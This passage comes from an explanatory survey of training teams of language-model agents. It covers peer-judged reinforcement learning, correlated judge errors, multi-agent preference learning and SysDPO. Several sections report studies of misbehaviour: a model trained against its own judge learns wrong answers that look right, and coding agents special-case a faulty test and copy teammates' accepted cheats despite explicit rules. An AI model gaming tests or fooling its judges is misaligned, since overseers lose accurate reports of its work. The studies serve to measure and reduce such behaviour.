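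The gains vary a lot between those four ways. These are the scores on GSM8K for a Qwen model with three billion parameters, where "one agent" means that a single model played all three roles during training:

| How the model answers | Untrained | Trained with one agent | Trained with four agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly | 84.0% | 83.2% | 85.4% |
| Vote over several of its own answers | 85.4% | 84.4% | 87.2% |
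| AutoGen conversation between agents | 52.6% | 73.4% | 72.4% |
| Debate | 84.6% | 85.2% | 85.2% |

The headline result is a gain of 19.8 points in AutoGen, a standard set-up for conversations between agents. But the untrained model did far worse in AutoGen than on its own, and even the trained agents scored lower than one untrained agent answering directly. A single agent that proposed, criticised and scored its own work got the same benefit. A larger Qwen model, which could already handle AutoGen before training, gained only 2.6 points. Training probably taught the small model to get through such a conversation without breaking down, and it didn't need other agents to learn that.

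The case for learning from other agents rests on the smaller gains, those in direct answers. Averaged over the seven benchmarks, direct answers improved by 1.5 points after training with four agents and by 0.1 after training with one. This comparison is also flawed, because each of the four agents trained on about four times as many samples as the single one. The best evidence comes from pairs, where two Qwen agents gained 0.3 points on direct answers and a Qwen agent paired with a Llama agent gained 2.2. The mixed pair also did better at voting and debate, but worse in AutoGen.

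The rewards were poor at identifying correct solutions. By the end of training, about 50% of the solutions they marked as correct were correct, compared with about 46% of the model's answers on the validation questions. A signal this weak can still help over many thousands of samples if its errors are random, but if the judges' errors follow a pattern, the agents learn that pattern.

### When the judge shares the author's mistakes

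Suppose the coder treats every fourth year as a leap year, so the accounts program gives February 2100 a 29th day. A reviewer running on the same model probably makes the same mistake and passes the program. People sometimes call this collusion between author and judge, but neither agent has to intend it.

Using a different model for the review helps less than one might expect, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard with four options per question, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. Sharing a developer added only about two percentage points. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike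 and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend with another measure. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade the others, this inflated the scores of models weaker than the grader, especially those from the same provider.

Shared mistakes seem to be a larger problem than a judge's preference for its own model family's style, for which there is little evidence. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a Gemma judge favoured its own family by 3.8% and a Llama judge by 2.6%, while a Qwen judge disfavoured its own by 2.8%. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no measurable preference in any of three families.

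Training can make the problem much worse. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had one Qwen model write answers to GSM8K questions, judge them without an answer key, and train with DPO to prefer the answers it had accepted. The model had to answer without working through the problem first, which kept its accuracy low. After two rounds, the judge's pass rate had risen from 72% to 94% while the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%, so the model had learned to write wrong answers that looked right to the judge. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead and changed nothing else, the pass rate did not inflate. With a Gemma model as both writer and judge, the inflation appeared in three of five repetitions.

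The new errors also fooled judges not used in the training. The share of wrong answers accepted rose from 76% to 92% for a Gemma judge and from 48% to 57% for a Llama judge. When a Qwen, a Llama and a Gemma judge all had to agree, 55% of the wrong answers still passed. Training a Qwen author against a Llama judge left a gap of 40 percentage points between pass rate and accuracy.

Zhou gives a simple limit on how large this gap can get. If a share $a$ of the answers are correct, and the judge accepts a share $f$ of the wrong ones and rejects a share $m$ of the correct ones, then

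$$\text{pass rate} - a = (1-a)f - am \le 1 - a$$

An author that is nearly always right gives the judge few wrong answers to accept by mistake, so there is little to exploit. When Zhou let the model reason step by step, accuracy started at 84% and the gap after training was only 9 points. The danger is greatest on tasks that are hard for the author, which are also the tasks where it has the most to learn.

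Requiring the judge to write down its own answer before making any comparison nearly removed the problem. The judge then accepted 1.2% of the wrong answers, even though the proposed answer was in view the whole time. When it was told only to recompute the answer and check the proposed one against it, it accepted 72%. A judge that answers first will accept a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake independently, but the method works only if the judge can solve the problem. On coding problems, the smallest judge, with 1.7 billion parameters, did slightly worse when it answered first because its own solutions were mostly wrong. A judge with a shared false belief about leap years would also write down the wrong date.

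### How one accepted cheat spreads

All these methods deliberately give agents their peers' views as feedback, but agents in a team also learn from reading each other's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six models and 20,111 agents to study how cheating spreads between agents. An agent here means one session of a model, counted again in each round. Vaid fixed the design, sample size and analysis of each experiment before running it.

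Each agent got a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong value, so no correct program could pass them all. In the accounts program, such a test might expect April to have 31 days. The instructions forbade special treatment of test inputs and told agents to write "ABORT" and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An honest coder would submit correct code that fails the test, or report the problem, while a cheating coder would add a line that returns 31 when the test asks about April. Vaid counted a submission as cheating if it passed the faulty test by naming particular test inputs, adjusting a value to fit, or changing the test file. A detector flagged suspicious code, and language models that didn't know which condition the code came from confirmed each case.

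Agents in teams could open a record of their teammates' submissions, usually labeled "accepted" or "rejected". In most experiments, Vaid planted this record, using code from an agent that had cheated, and changed one feature at a time. Each condition typically had 84 agents, six on each of the same 14 problems. Fresh sessions of one model differ only by chance, so comparing conditions works like a randomized trial.

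Working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In live teams, 94% of agents who saw a teammate's cheating accepted also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. These widely reported numbers overstate the effect of seeing a teammate cheat. Whether an agent saw cheating depended on what its teammates did with the same problem, and some problems probably tempt all agents more than others. The teams' instructions also said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Even without teammates, this sentence led 30 of 68 agents to cheat.

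The planted records give a better estimate, and the effect is still very large. When the record contained one accepted cheat instead of none, the cheating rate rose from 44% to 96% in the main model, GPT-5.6 Luna. It rose from 9% to 86% in GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% in GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Claude models aren't immune in general, though. Vaid cites another 2026 study in which the earlier Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

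#### What rejection changed

Fewer agents copied the same cheat when it was labelled as rejected, but most still did. A line saying that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance and penalized the cheater cut copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and assigned the labels. It approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat still cheated.

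Vaid offers two explanations, and both seem partly right. Agents treat an accepted cheat as permission, and they often cited the acceptance in their written reasoning. A cheat also shows them how to pass a test that every honest attempt fails, even if the cheat was rejected. Even a working cheat with no author and no label raised cheating among agents working alone from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60. Deleting rejected cheats from the record might therefore work better than labelling them, but Vaid didn't test this.

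Warnings against cheating worked well if they came early. When the record had no labels, a message from an honest agent in the team chat cut the number of agents cheating from 54 of 84 to 18. Once the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82% still cheated after the warning. A similar warning had almost no effect when it was placed in the record above an honest agent's code. Vaid recommends accepting work only after hidden tests, and warning the team before any work is accepted.

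#### Networks, and whether the habit lasts

Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test how far cheating would spread from one agent. Each agent saw the previous code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were always honest. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of the others who cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. When they posted warnings, it was 12%. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, against 2% of the rest. After the first cheat, the agents' own choices determined who had a cheating neighbour, so this comparison is weaker evidence of copying than those that used planted records. Some agents also cheated without an example to copy. In a separate experiment, 14% cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, and none did with an empty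 record.

The habit carried over to a new problem only while the agent remembered the old one. When agents worked on both problems in a single conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat in the first problem's record cheated on the second, whose record was empty. The rate was 32% for agents whose first record was also empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on their second problem. The models' weights never changed, so clearing the context mostly removed the habit. It could last if developers train on runs that contain accepted cheats, or if agents keep the cheats in a shared memory.

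Cheating has also spread outside these experiments. The Next Web reported in *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* that fraudulent proofs spread among agents through a shared library of accepted work. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes another group of agents in which bad behaviour seemed to spread through messages, but the agents that found the messages may already have been looking for ways to cheat.

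### Group size and collective bias

Agents can also develop a shared habit that none of them started with. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) had agents play a naming game in which two agents meet at random and each picks one of two words. They gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five meetings, and none sees the whole group. The researchers measured how likely each of four models was to pick each word after every possible history, then used these probabilities to simulate groups of two to many thousands of agents.

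Nearly every group settled on one word, but often not the one its members first preferred. In groups of 24, the game sometimes strengthened a preference, sometimes created one in neutral agents, and sometimes reversed one. The four models had nearly identical initial leanings between "her" and "his", but Qwen and Phi groups settled on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama groups settled on "his". A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more leaned toward "gay".

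This is possible because an agent's first choice, made with an empty memory, matters only briefly. After that, the outcome depends on how the model responds to a mixed history. If it picks one word slightly more often than the history suggests, the next agents see that word more often and become still more likely to pick it. In a small group, chance can outweigh this preference. Luck alone typically moves a word's share by about 10 percentage points among 24 evenly split agents, but by only half a point among 10,000, so even a slight preference decides the outcome in the larger group. Flint and colleagues found that above a certain size, groups that reached agreement always chose the same word. The threshold ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Tests on a single agent or a small team can therefore miss a bias that is certain to appear in a large one.

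### Correction or imitation

In the naming game, copying is the right strategy because a word is correct if the other agents use it. In tasks like programming, where correctness doesn't depend on what teammates wrote, peer feedback helps only if agents move toward right answers more readily than toward wrong ones. They therefore need something other than popularity to guide them.

*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) extends the model of Choi and colleagues and proves that debate improves beliefs on average if agents give more weight to confident peers and more confident agents are more likely to be right. Zhou's experiment suggests that the second condition may not hold, since training against a judge can produce wrong answers that look as good as right ones.

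Using a variety of models is another candidate, and it helped in CoMAS, but it doesn't make debate better than voting. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) tested small models and found that mixed teams of three scored about one point lower after debate than with a simple vote, and mixed pairs about two points lower. Giving more weight to the votes of stronger members widened the gap. Teams of weak models improved from 61.5% to 74.2% after their first exchange, then got worse in later rounds. A possible explanation is that the first exchange brings in independent attempts, while later ones mostly repeat what everyone has already read.

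The most dependable corrections came from agents that could check the work independently. Zhou's judge had its own answer, and the critic in the copper wire example could convert the units itself. But an independent check isn't enough if the agent trusts approval more. Vaid's agents had a correct program and an explicit rule, and most still gave way when the record showed approval of something else. In the accounts team, the reviewer could work out a few balances by hand before opening the coder's program, then run the program and compare. This check would not reveal that the specification had left out the export function the shopkeeper wanted.

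## What preference data must cover when several agents act

The team has to learn what the shopkeeper wants by studying her judgments. People label slowly, so developers often collect a fixed set of comparisons and train on it afterwards, which researchers call offline learning. No fixed set can include every combination of actions a planner, a coder and a reviewer might take, so developers need to know which combinations matter.

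*Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gave the first theoretical answer to what preference labels must contain for any method to succeed. Practical methods already existed, but they could use only what the labels contained. Zhu, Qiu and colleagues, in *Decoding Global Preferences*, had proposed one that models how the agents' actions depend on one another and on earlier steps.

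### Games and the Nash gap

The theory treats a team as a Markov game with $n$ agents. At each step $h$, the game is in some state $s_h$, and every agent picks an action. Agent $i$ then receives a reward $R_{i,h}(s_h, \mathbf{a}_h)$, which depends on the actions of all the agents, written together as $\mathbf{a}_h$. Those actions also determine the probabilities of the next state. For the accounts team, the state would be the specification, the code and the messages so far. An agent's policy $\pi_i$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and its value is the total reward it can expect over the $H$ steps of a run:

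$$V_i^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{h=0}^{H-1} R_{i,h}(s_h, \mathbf{a}_h)\Big]$$

Since the agents may have different rewards, there may be no set of policies that is best for all of them. The theory looks for a Nash equilibrium instead, where no agent can increase its own value by changing only its own policy. The Nash gap measures how far a set of policies is from this:

$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi) = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\max_{\pi_i'} V_i^{\pi_i',\,\pi_{-i}} - V_i^{\pi}\Big)$$

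Here $\pi_{-i}$ stands for the policies of all agents except $i$. Each term is the most that one agent could gain by changing only its own policy, so the gap is zero at an equilibrium and positive otherwise.

A team can have a gap of zero and still not work well. Suppose the coder and the reviewer share a reward of 2 if both write dates in the international format, 1 if both use the local format, and 0 if they differ. Both using the local format is an equilibrium, because switching alone would reduce the reward to 0, but it earns half as much as both using the international format.

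Each comparison in the data contains two runs, $\tau$ and $\tau'$, with a separate label for each agent. The labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, applied to that agent's total reward:

$$P(\tau \text{ is better for agent } i) = \sigma\Big(\sum_h R_{i,h}(\tau) - \sum_h R_{i,h}(\tau')\Big)$$

For the accounts team, someone would have to say separately which run was better by the planner's, the coder's and the reviewer's standards. If all three agents have the same reward, one team-level preference label is enough.

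### Two games with the same labels

With only one agent, the data need to cover just one good policy. This is single-policy coverage. The agent can be pessimistic about everything else: it estimates a value for each policy that the true value is unlikely to fall below, then picks the policy with the highest such estimate. Write $\underline{V}$ for this cautious estimate, $\pi^*$ for the good policy that the data cover and $\hat\pi$ for the one the agent picks. Then

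$$V^{\hat\pi} \;\ge\; \underline{V}^{\hat\pi} \;\ge\; \underline{V}^{\pi^*} \;\ge\; V^{\pi^*} - \varepsilon$$

The error $\varepsilon$ is small because the data cover $\pi^*$ well. Labels show only differences in reward, so these values are relative to a reference behaviour that is also in the data. The agent may have missed an even better policy, but it does nearly as well as $\pi^*$ without learning how bad the poorly covered policies are.

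This fails with several agents. Checking that a set of policies is an equilibrium requires knowing what each agent would get by acting differently, which runs of the equilibrium never show. In the two games in the table, two players each choose A or B. Each entry gives the first player's reward, then the second's.

| Choices | Game one | Game two |
|---|---|---|
| A, A | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| A, B | 3, 0 | 0, 3 |
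| B, A | 0, 3 | 3, 0 |
| B, B | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

In game one, A is better for each player whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is (A, A). In game two, B is always better, so the only equilibrium is (B, B). Suppose the data compare only (A, A) with (B, B). In either game, each player's labels favour (A, A) with probability $\sigma(2-1) \approx 0.73$. The data include the equilibrium of each game, but no number of these labels would be enough to tell which game produced them.

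Mixing the choices doesn't help much. Say the first player chooses A with probability $p$ and the second with probability $q$. Choosing B costs a player 2 in game one, and choosing A costs a player 1 in game two, so the gaps are

$$\mathrm{Gap}_1 = 4 - 2(p+q), \qquad \mathrm{Gap}_2 = p+q$$

The larger gap is smallest when $p+q = \tfrac{4}{3}$, where both gaps equal $\tfrac{4}{3}$. Any method that uses only these labels therefore has a gap of at least $\tfrac{4}{3}$ in one of the games.

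Game two is a prisoner's dilemma that also shows how the equilibrium can differ from what a developer wants. Both players do better at (A, A) than at the equilibrium, and the labels correctly reflect this. A developer who controls both agents could have them play A. The equilibrium matters if the agents will keep adapting to their own rewards, or if they belong to different people.

The counterexample also depends on the players having different rewards. If the whole team shares one reward, developers can treat it as a single agent that picks a joint action. The pessimistic argument then works again and leads to policies that perform at most $\varepsilon$ worse than the covered ones. If the covered ones are the best possible, no agent can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing alone, so the Nash gap is at most $n\varepsilon$. For the shopkeeper's team, which has one customer and one product,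 covering a single excellent way of working would be enough in principle. But nobody knows beforehand which way that is, and if the data cover only a mediocre one, the team is guaranteed only roughly mediocre performance.

### One change at a time

When rewards differ, the data must also cover every case where one agent departs from the equilibrium and the others stay with it, a condition called unilateral coverage. In game one, this means adding (A, B) and (B, A) to the comparisons. The first player's label between (A, A) and (B, A) then favours (A, A) with probability $\sigma(2-0) \approx 0.88$ in game one and $\sigma(2-3) \approx 0.27$ in game two, so a few such labels are usually enough to distinguish the games.

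To see why this is enough, take any candidate set of policies and estimate its gap as unfavourably as the data allow. Use a high estimate for what each agent could gain by departing from it, and a low estimate for what the agent gets now. This estimated gap is at least as large as the true one. For the equilibrium $\pi^*$, the data cover every quantity in the formula, so its estimated gap is close to zero. A method that picks the candidate $\hat\pi$ with the smallest estimate therefore has

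$$\mathrm{Gap}(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \widehat{\mathrm{Gap}}(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \widehat{\mathrm{Gap}}(\pi^*) \;\le\; \varepsilon$$

The data need to cover only the equilibrium and the combinations of policies in which a single agent departs from it. If three agents each have ten possible policies, that is $1 + 3 \times 9 = 28$ of the 1,000 combinations. With seven agents, it is 64 of ten million.

This condition is somewhat circular, because developers need a good idea of where the equilibrium is before they can collect departures from it. In practice, they can train a competent team by other means, then record runs in which they replace one member with a different agent.

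### Tests in small games

*Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* tested these ideas in four simple environments. In Spread, agents cover several landmarks without colliding, and in Tag, a group chases a faster runner. In Reference, two agents each know where the other should go, and in Overcooked, two cooks share a kitchen. The datasets ranged from expert runs alone to mixtures that included runs where one agent departed from the expert strategy and runs by weaker agents. Some tests used larger teams of up to seven agents. The preference labels were computed from the game's rewards rather than collected from people. *M3HF* (2025) points out another limitation, that the comparisons came from runs recorded in advance, in a single phase, so nobody could respond to the agents as they learned. Its method takes in human feedback over several phases of training.

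*Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* reports that the experiments confirmed the importance of one-agent departures. But a dataset of only expert runs has another weakness, which would also hurt a single agent. Two expert runs are usually about equally good, so the label comparing them is nearly random and gives little information about what makes a run good. Adding almost any worse runs would provide some contrast, whether or not exactly one agent had changed.

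The researchers also introduced two practical fixes. One addresses a problem with labels that depend only on a run's total reward, which let a reward model distribute that total over the steps in any way. A total of 10 over ten steps could be 1 per step, or 10 on one step and nothing on the others, and the predicted labels would be the same. The fix penalises squared differences between the rewards of neighbouring steps. The even distribution incurs no penalty, while a single spike in the middle of the run incurs a penalty of $10^2 + 10^2 = 200$. Agents usually learn faster from a steady reward than from a rare one. But when a single step decides the result, such as when the planner leaves the export function out of the specification, smoothing gives much of the blame to steps that did no harm.

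The other fix penalizes actions that are rare in the dataset, much as RLHF penalizes drifting away from the starting model. This made training more stable and more effective, but it can't make up for missing departures. With labels on only (A, A) and (B, B), a penalty would keep both players at (A, A) in game two, which would look like an equilibrium only because the method undervalues departures that aren't in the dataset.

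### Learning without a reward model

Fitting a reward model and then training against it gives errors two chances to enter. Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2025), in *O-MAPL*, removed the reward model for teams that share one reward, where each comparison needs only a team-level preference. Their method uses two functions. $Q(s,\mathbf{a})$ is the value of taking the joint action $\mathbf{a}$ in state $s$ and acting well afterwards, and $V(s)$ is the value of being in the state. The reward for a step is then whatever remains after subtracting the value of the next state $s'$:

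$$r(s,\mathbf{a}) = Q(s,\mathbf{a}) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big]$$

where $\gamma$, a number below 1, discounts later rewards. Every $Q$ corresponds to exactly one reward function, so the method can put the right-hand side into the Bradley–Terry model and fit $Q$ to the labels directly. DPO uses a similar substitution to train one language model.

A team has too many joint actions to learn a separate value for each, so O-MAPL builds $Q$ from a weighted sum of smaller functions, one per agent. Each agent then learns to imitate its own actions in the data, with each action weighted by $e^{(Q-V)/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$, a joint action one point better than the state's value gets a weight of 2.7, and one a point worse gets 0.37. All agents' actions in a step get the same weight, so an agent's action can get a high weight even when its teammates did the useful work. Bui and colleagues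 proved that the separately trained policies are together optimal for the team's version of this objective.

They tested the method on 19 battles in the strategy game StarCraft II, where each agent controls one unit, with 2,000 comparisons per battle. No preference data labelled by people existed for such teams, so they made labels in two ways. A simple rule preferred whichever run came from the more skilled team, and GPT-4o judged the runs from a description of what happened. These are the win rates averaged over all 19 battles:

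| Method | Rule-based labels | GPT-4o labels |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate the preferred runs | 25.8% | 29.9% |
| Train each agent independently | 22.8% | 26.6% |
| Fit a reward model, then train | 24.4% | 29.5% |
| No reward model, agents weighted equally | 32.5% | 35.6% |
| O-MAPL | 35.1% | 38.5% |

The two-stage method did no better than plain imitation. The version of O-MAPL with equal weights had most of the full version's advantage over the two-stage method, so dropping the reward model probably mattered more than learning how to weight the agents. However, the two-stage method also used a different training algorithm. With rule-based labels, O-MAPL beat the equal-weights version in 16 battles, usually by a few points. Results were similar on three simulated robots, where different agents controlled different parts of the body. O-MAPL had a clear lead on one robot and small leads on the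 other two.

GPT-4o's labels helped every method. The rule marks a run as worse if it came from a weaker team, even if that team played well in that run, while GPT-4o could judge the run itself. It had a detailed account of each unit's health and position, much more than the shopkeeper knows about her accounts program.

### When some labels are false

Real labels contain mistakes, and someone might also plant false ones. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who can read the whole dataset and alter up to a fraction $\epsilon$ of the comparisons, changing the runs as well as the labels. It also assumes that honest labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, with one label per agent, and that the game is linear, meaning that rewards and next-state probabilities are weighted sums of $d$ known features.

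Their methods fit each agent's reward while discarding comparisons that look inconsistent with the rest, then choose the policies with the smallest estimated gap. With $m$ comparisons, and leaving out factors that depend on the game, the guarantees are roughly

$$\text{uniform coverage: } \; n\epsilon + \frac{n}{\sqrt{m}} \qquad\qquad \text{unilateral coverage: } \; n\sqrt{\epsilon} + \frac{n}{\sqrt{m}}$$

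Uniform coverage means that the data provide information about every feature, which rarely happens in practice. Collecting more comparisons shrinks only the second term, so if a constant share of the labels is false, some error remains however much data is collected. Cutting that share from 4% to 1% reduces the first term by about three quarters under uniform coverage, but only by half under unilateral coverage.

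Thin coverage makes an attack easier because the attacker can concentrate on the rare comparisons. Suppose 2,000 comparisons include 20 that show what happens when the coder departs from the specification. An attacker who alters 1% of the data can reverse all 20 and make the departure look attractive. A tired person who mislabels 1% of the comparisons at random would probably reverse at most one of them.

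For uniform coverage, the full formula for the guarantee includes a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps, so the guarantee is useless for a run with hundreds of steps. The methods for finding a Nash equilibrium also check every possible set of policies, which takes far too long. Nika and colleagues therefore give a faster method that looks for a coarse correlated equilibrium. In this weaker form of equilibrium, the agents may coordinate through a shared random signal, and none can gain by deciding in advance to ignore it. The faster method's error still grows with $\sqrt{\epsilon}$.

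### Language models

Similar coverage conditions appear in work on a single language model. People's preferences can run in a circle, where answer A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and no reward can represent this. Some methods therefore look for a model whose answers no rival model can beat more than half the time, which is the equilibrium of a game between two models. *REBEL* (2024) found that its guarantee for this goal needs much more than single-policy coverage, because the data must give a reasonable probability to every answer that any rival might write. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) relaxes this requirement. Its guarantee depends on the rival with the best balance of strength and coverage, so the data needn't cover the worst case.

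For teams of language models, the theory's most useful advice is to change one agent at a time. If the accounts team does a job twice with only the planner replaced, and the shopkeeper clearly prefers one of the programs, the planner is the likely reason. One pair of runs isn't enough to be sure, because the same agents can produce different programs on two attempts. But these comparisons provide information that ordinary records lack, such as what would have happened if the orchestrator had not called in the reviewer.

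Preference data cannot cover every such change. An agent with ten reasonable choices for each of 100 words has $10^{100}$ possible responses, so the model has to generalise from a tiny sample of them. Linear games assume a known list of features that makes this generalisation safe, but nobody has such a list for the text that agents write. If all the agents share one set of weights, changes in only one agent's behaviour would have to come from different prompts or from separate copies of the model.

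Labels for each agent are also hard to get. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference* (2026) argues that judging whole runs becomes impractical as teams grow, and that asking which of two agents contributed more makes little sense if their roles differ. The shopkeeper, for example, can say which program she prefers but not which run was better for the reviewer.

Developers can also avoid relying on a fixed dataset. *Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning* (2026) has the current agents produce new runs in every round of training, so the comparisons reflect the team's behaviour as it changes. Coverage then depends less on predicting what the agents will do, but people have to keep labelling throughout training.

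## One preference label for a chain of models: SysDPO

When a user asks ChatGPT for three pictures of a cat getting angrier, the language model GPT-4 writes three captions and passes them to the image generator DALL·E. *Aligning Compound AI Systems via System-level DPO* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows two results of this request. In the first, GPT-4 asked for a calm, a slightly irritated and a very angry cat. In the second, it asked for a slightly annoyed, an angry and a furious one. Both sets of captions get steadily angrier, so someone who read only the captions would have had little reason to prefer either set. DALL·E followed both sets accurately, but only the second set of pictures shows a clear progression. GPT-4 had asked for realistic images in the first set and cartoons in the second, and a slight frown may be easier to see on a cartoon cat.

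Wang and colleagues' method, SysDPO, extends DPO to train all the models in such a chain on preference labels for the final result.

### Why the label does not split

Training works by calculating how a tiny change in each weight would change the result. Within one model, this calculation can run back through every layer, but it can't run back through the text that one model passes to another. A tiny change in GPT-4's weights slightly shifts the probabilities of words, while the caption itself either stays the same or changes by at least a whole word. So no gradient runs from the picture back to GPT-4's weights.

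One way around this would be to train each model separately on its own preference labels, but a preference for the whole result doesn't always split into preferences for the parts. Suppose the language model can use mild or strong wording, and the image model can draw captions literally or exaggerate them. Mild wording works only with exaggeration, and strong wording only with literal drawing:

| Reward | Literal drawing | Exaggerated drawing |
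|---|---|---|
| Mild wording | 0 | 1 |
| Strong wording | 1 | 0 |

If the reward were the sum of a separate score for each model, the two diagonals of the table would have the same total, because each diagonal contains every wording and every drawing style once. The totals are 0 and 2, so no such scores can produce this table. Asking people which wording is better doesn't help, because the answer depends on the image model.

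### A joint loss for two models

Wang and colleagues describe the system as a directed acyclic graph. Each text or image is a node, arrows lead from what a model reads to what it writes, and no path returns to where it started. In the simplest case, the first model reads a request $x$ and writes $y$, and the second reads both and writes the final output $z$. The probability of the run is then a product with one factor per model:

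$$p(y,z \mid x) = p_1(y \mid x)\; p_2(z \mid x,y)$$

For the cat pictures, there is one factor for the captions and one for each of the three images.

DPO needs only the factor by which training has changed the probability of whatever people labelled, which here is the whole run. As in MAGRPO, the logarithm turns the product into a sum. Write $\rho_1(y)$ and $\rho_2(z)$ for the two models' factors. The loss for a preferred run $(y_w,z_w)$ and a rejected run $(y_l,z_l)$ is

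$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(\beta m)\big], \qquad m = \log\frac{\rho_1(y_w)}{\rho_1(y_l)} + \log\frac{\rho_2(z_w)}{\rho_2(z_l)}$$

Only the first term of $m$ depends on the first model's weights $\theta_1$, so

$$\nabla_{\theta_1}\mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(-\beta m)\,\big(\nabla_{\theta_1}\log p_1(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_{\theta_1}\log p_1(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Each model adjusts the probabilities of its own recorded outputs, so no gradient has to pass through the text. Only the shared factor $\sigma(-\beta m)$ links the models' updates. With $\beta = 0.5$, this factor starts at 0.5. If training makes each model's preferred output four times as likely relative to the rejected one, the ratio for the whole run grows by a factor of 16. The implied preference probability rises to 80%, and the shared factor falls to 0.2. The pair then has less influence on both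 models because together they already rank it correctly.

The sum in $m$ can still represent the table of wordings and drawing styles, because $\rho_2$ depends on the first model's output. The image model can learn to exaggerate mild captions and draw strong ones literally.

Like a shared reward, though, the loss doesn't show which model deserves the credit. If the coder adds an export function that the planner's specification left out, training on the shopkeeper's preference for the program also makes the incomplete specification more likely.

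### When nobody recorded the intermediate text

This version, SysDPO-Direct, needs a record of what each model wrote. Most preference datasets contain only a request and two final answers. For these, Wang and colleagues propose SysDPO-Sampling, which starts from the total probability of an answer over all possible drafts:

$$p(z \mid x) = \sum_{y} p_1(y \mid x)\; p_2(z \mid x,y)$$

There are too many possible drafts to add up, so the method keeps a few that are probable and different from one another, and generates new ones after each update. It finds them with diverse beam search, which penalizes a candidate for resembling those already chosen. In one example, where the supplied text didn't answer the question, ordinary sampling produced the same wrong answer twice. Diverse beam search produced one wrong answer and one draft that correctly said the question couldn't be answered.

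The sampled version also divides credit more precisely. Suppose drafts A and B are equally likely. The second model writes the preferred answer with probability 0.03 after reading A and 0.01 after reading B, so A accounts for 75% of that answer's overall probability and B for 25%. If the rejected answer is equally likely after either draft, each draft accounts for 50% of its probability. The first model's update depends on the difference between each draft's two shares, which is +25 points for A and −25 for B, so it learns to write drafts like A. If the second model ignores the drafts, the differences are zero and the first model learns nothing from the label.

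### What the guarantee requires

Wang and colleagues call a system perfectly aligned if its probabilities match people's preferences in a fixed way:

$$\frac{P(z_w \text{ preferred to } z_l)}{P(z_l \text{ preferred to } z_w)} = \left(\frac{p(z_w \mid x)}{p(z_l \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}$$

If people prefer one answer by four to one and $\beta = 0.5$, the system should write it 16 times as often as the other. SysDPO-Direct provably achieves this under ideal conditions: unlimited labels, models flexible enough to minimise the loss, a starting system that gives every output the same probability, and training data diverse enough that every combination of intermediate and final outputs can appear in it. People judge only the final output, so without this diversity the method could wrongly attribute a label to a feature of the intermediate outputs.

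Because the label doesn't depend on the draft, the proof implies that the ideal system must give every draft the same probability for any given answer. Its first model then writes random text, and its second ignores that text. The theorem shows that the loss leads to the right final answers, but not that the models learn to work together.

Real training starts from models that already write sensible drafts. The formula for DPO's best model, applied to whole runs and added up over the final answers, then gives

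$$p_1^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; p_{1,\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_{2,\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x,y)}\big[e^{r(x,z)/\beta}\big]$$

Here "ref" marks the models before training, and $r$ is the reward behind people's preferences. The first model should favour drafts that the original second model tends to turn into good answers. This is closer to what a developer wants from a team.

### Putting pictures in order

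The first experiment trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama language model together with Stable Diffusion, an image model. Each request was for three pictures in which some quality, such as the brightness of a garden or the thickness of ice on a lake, increased from one to the next. Stable Diffusion creates images by removing noise in many steps, and the exact probability of an image is too hard to compute. Wang and colleagues therefore used the model's error in predicting the noise to build an upper bound on the loss, and minimised that bound.

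No person labelled these pictures. GPT-4 wrote the requests, and an existing model rated how strongly each image showed the quality, from 0 to 1. For ratings $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$, a formula then scored the sequence:

$$q = (a_3 - a_1) - \Big|a_2 - \frac{a_1+a_3}{2}\Big|$$

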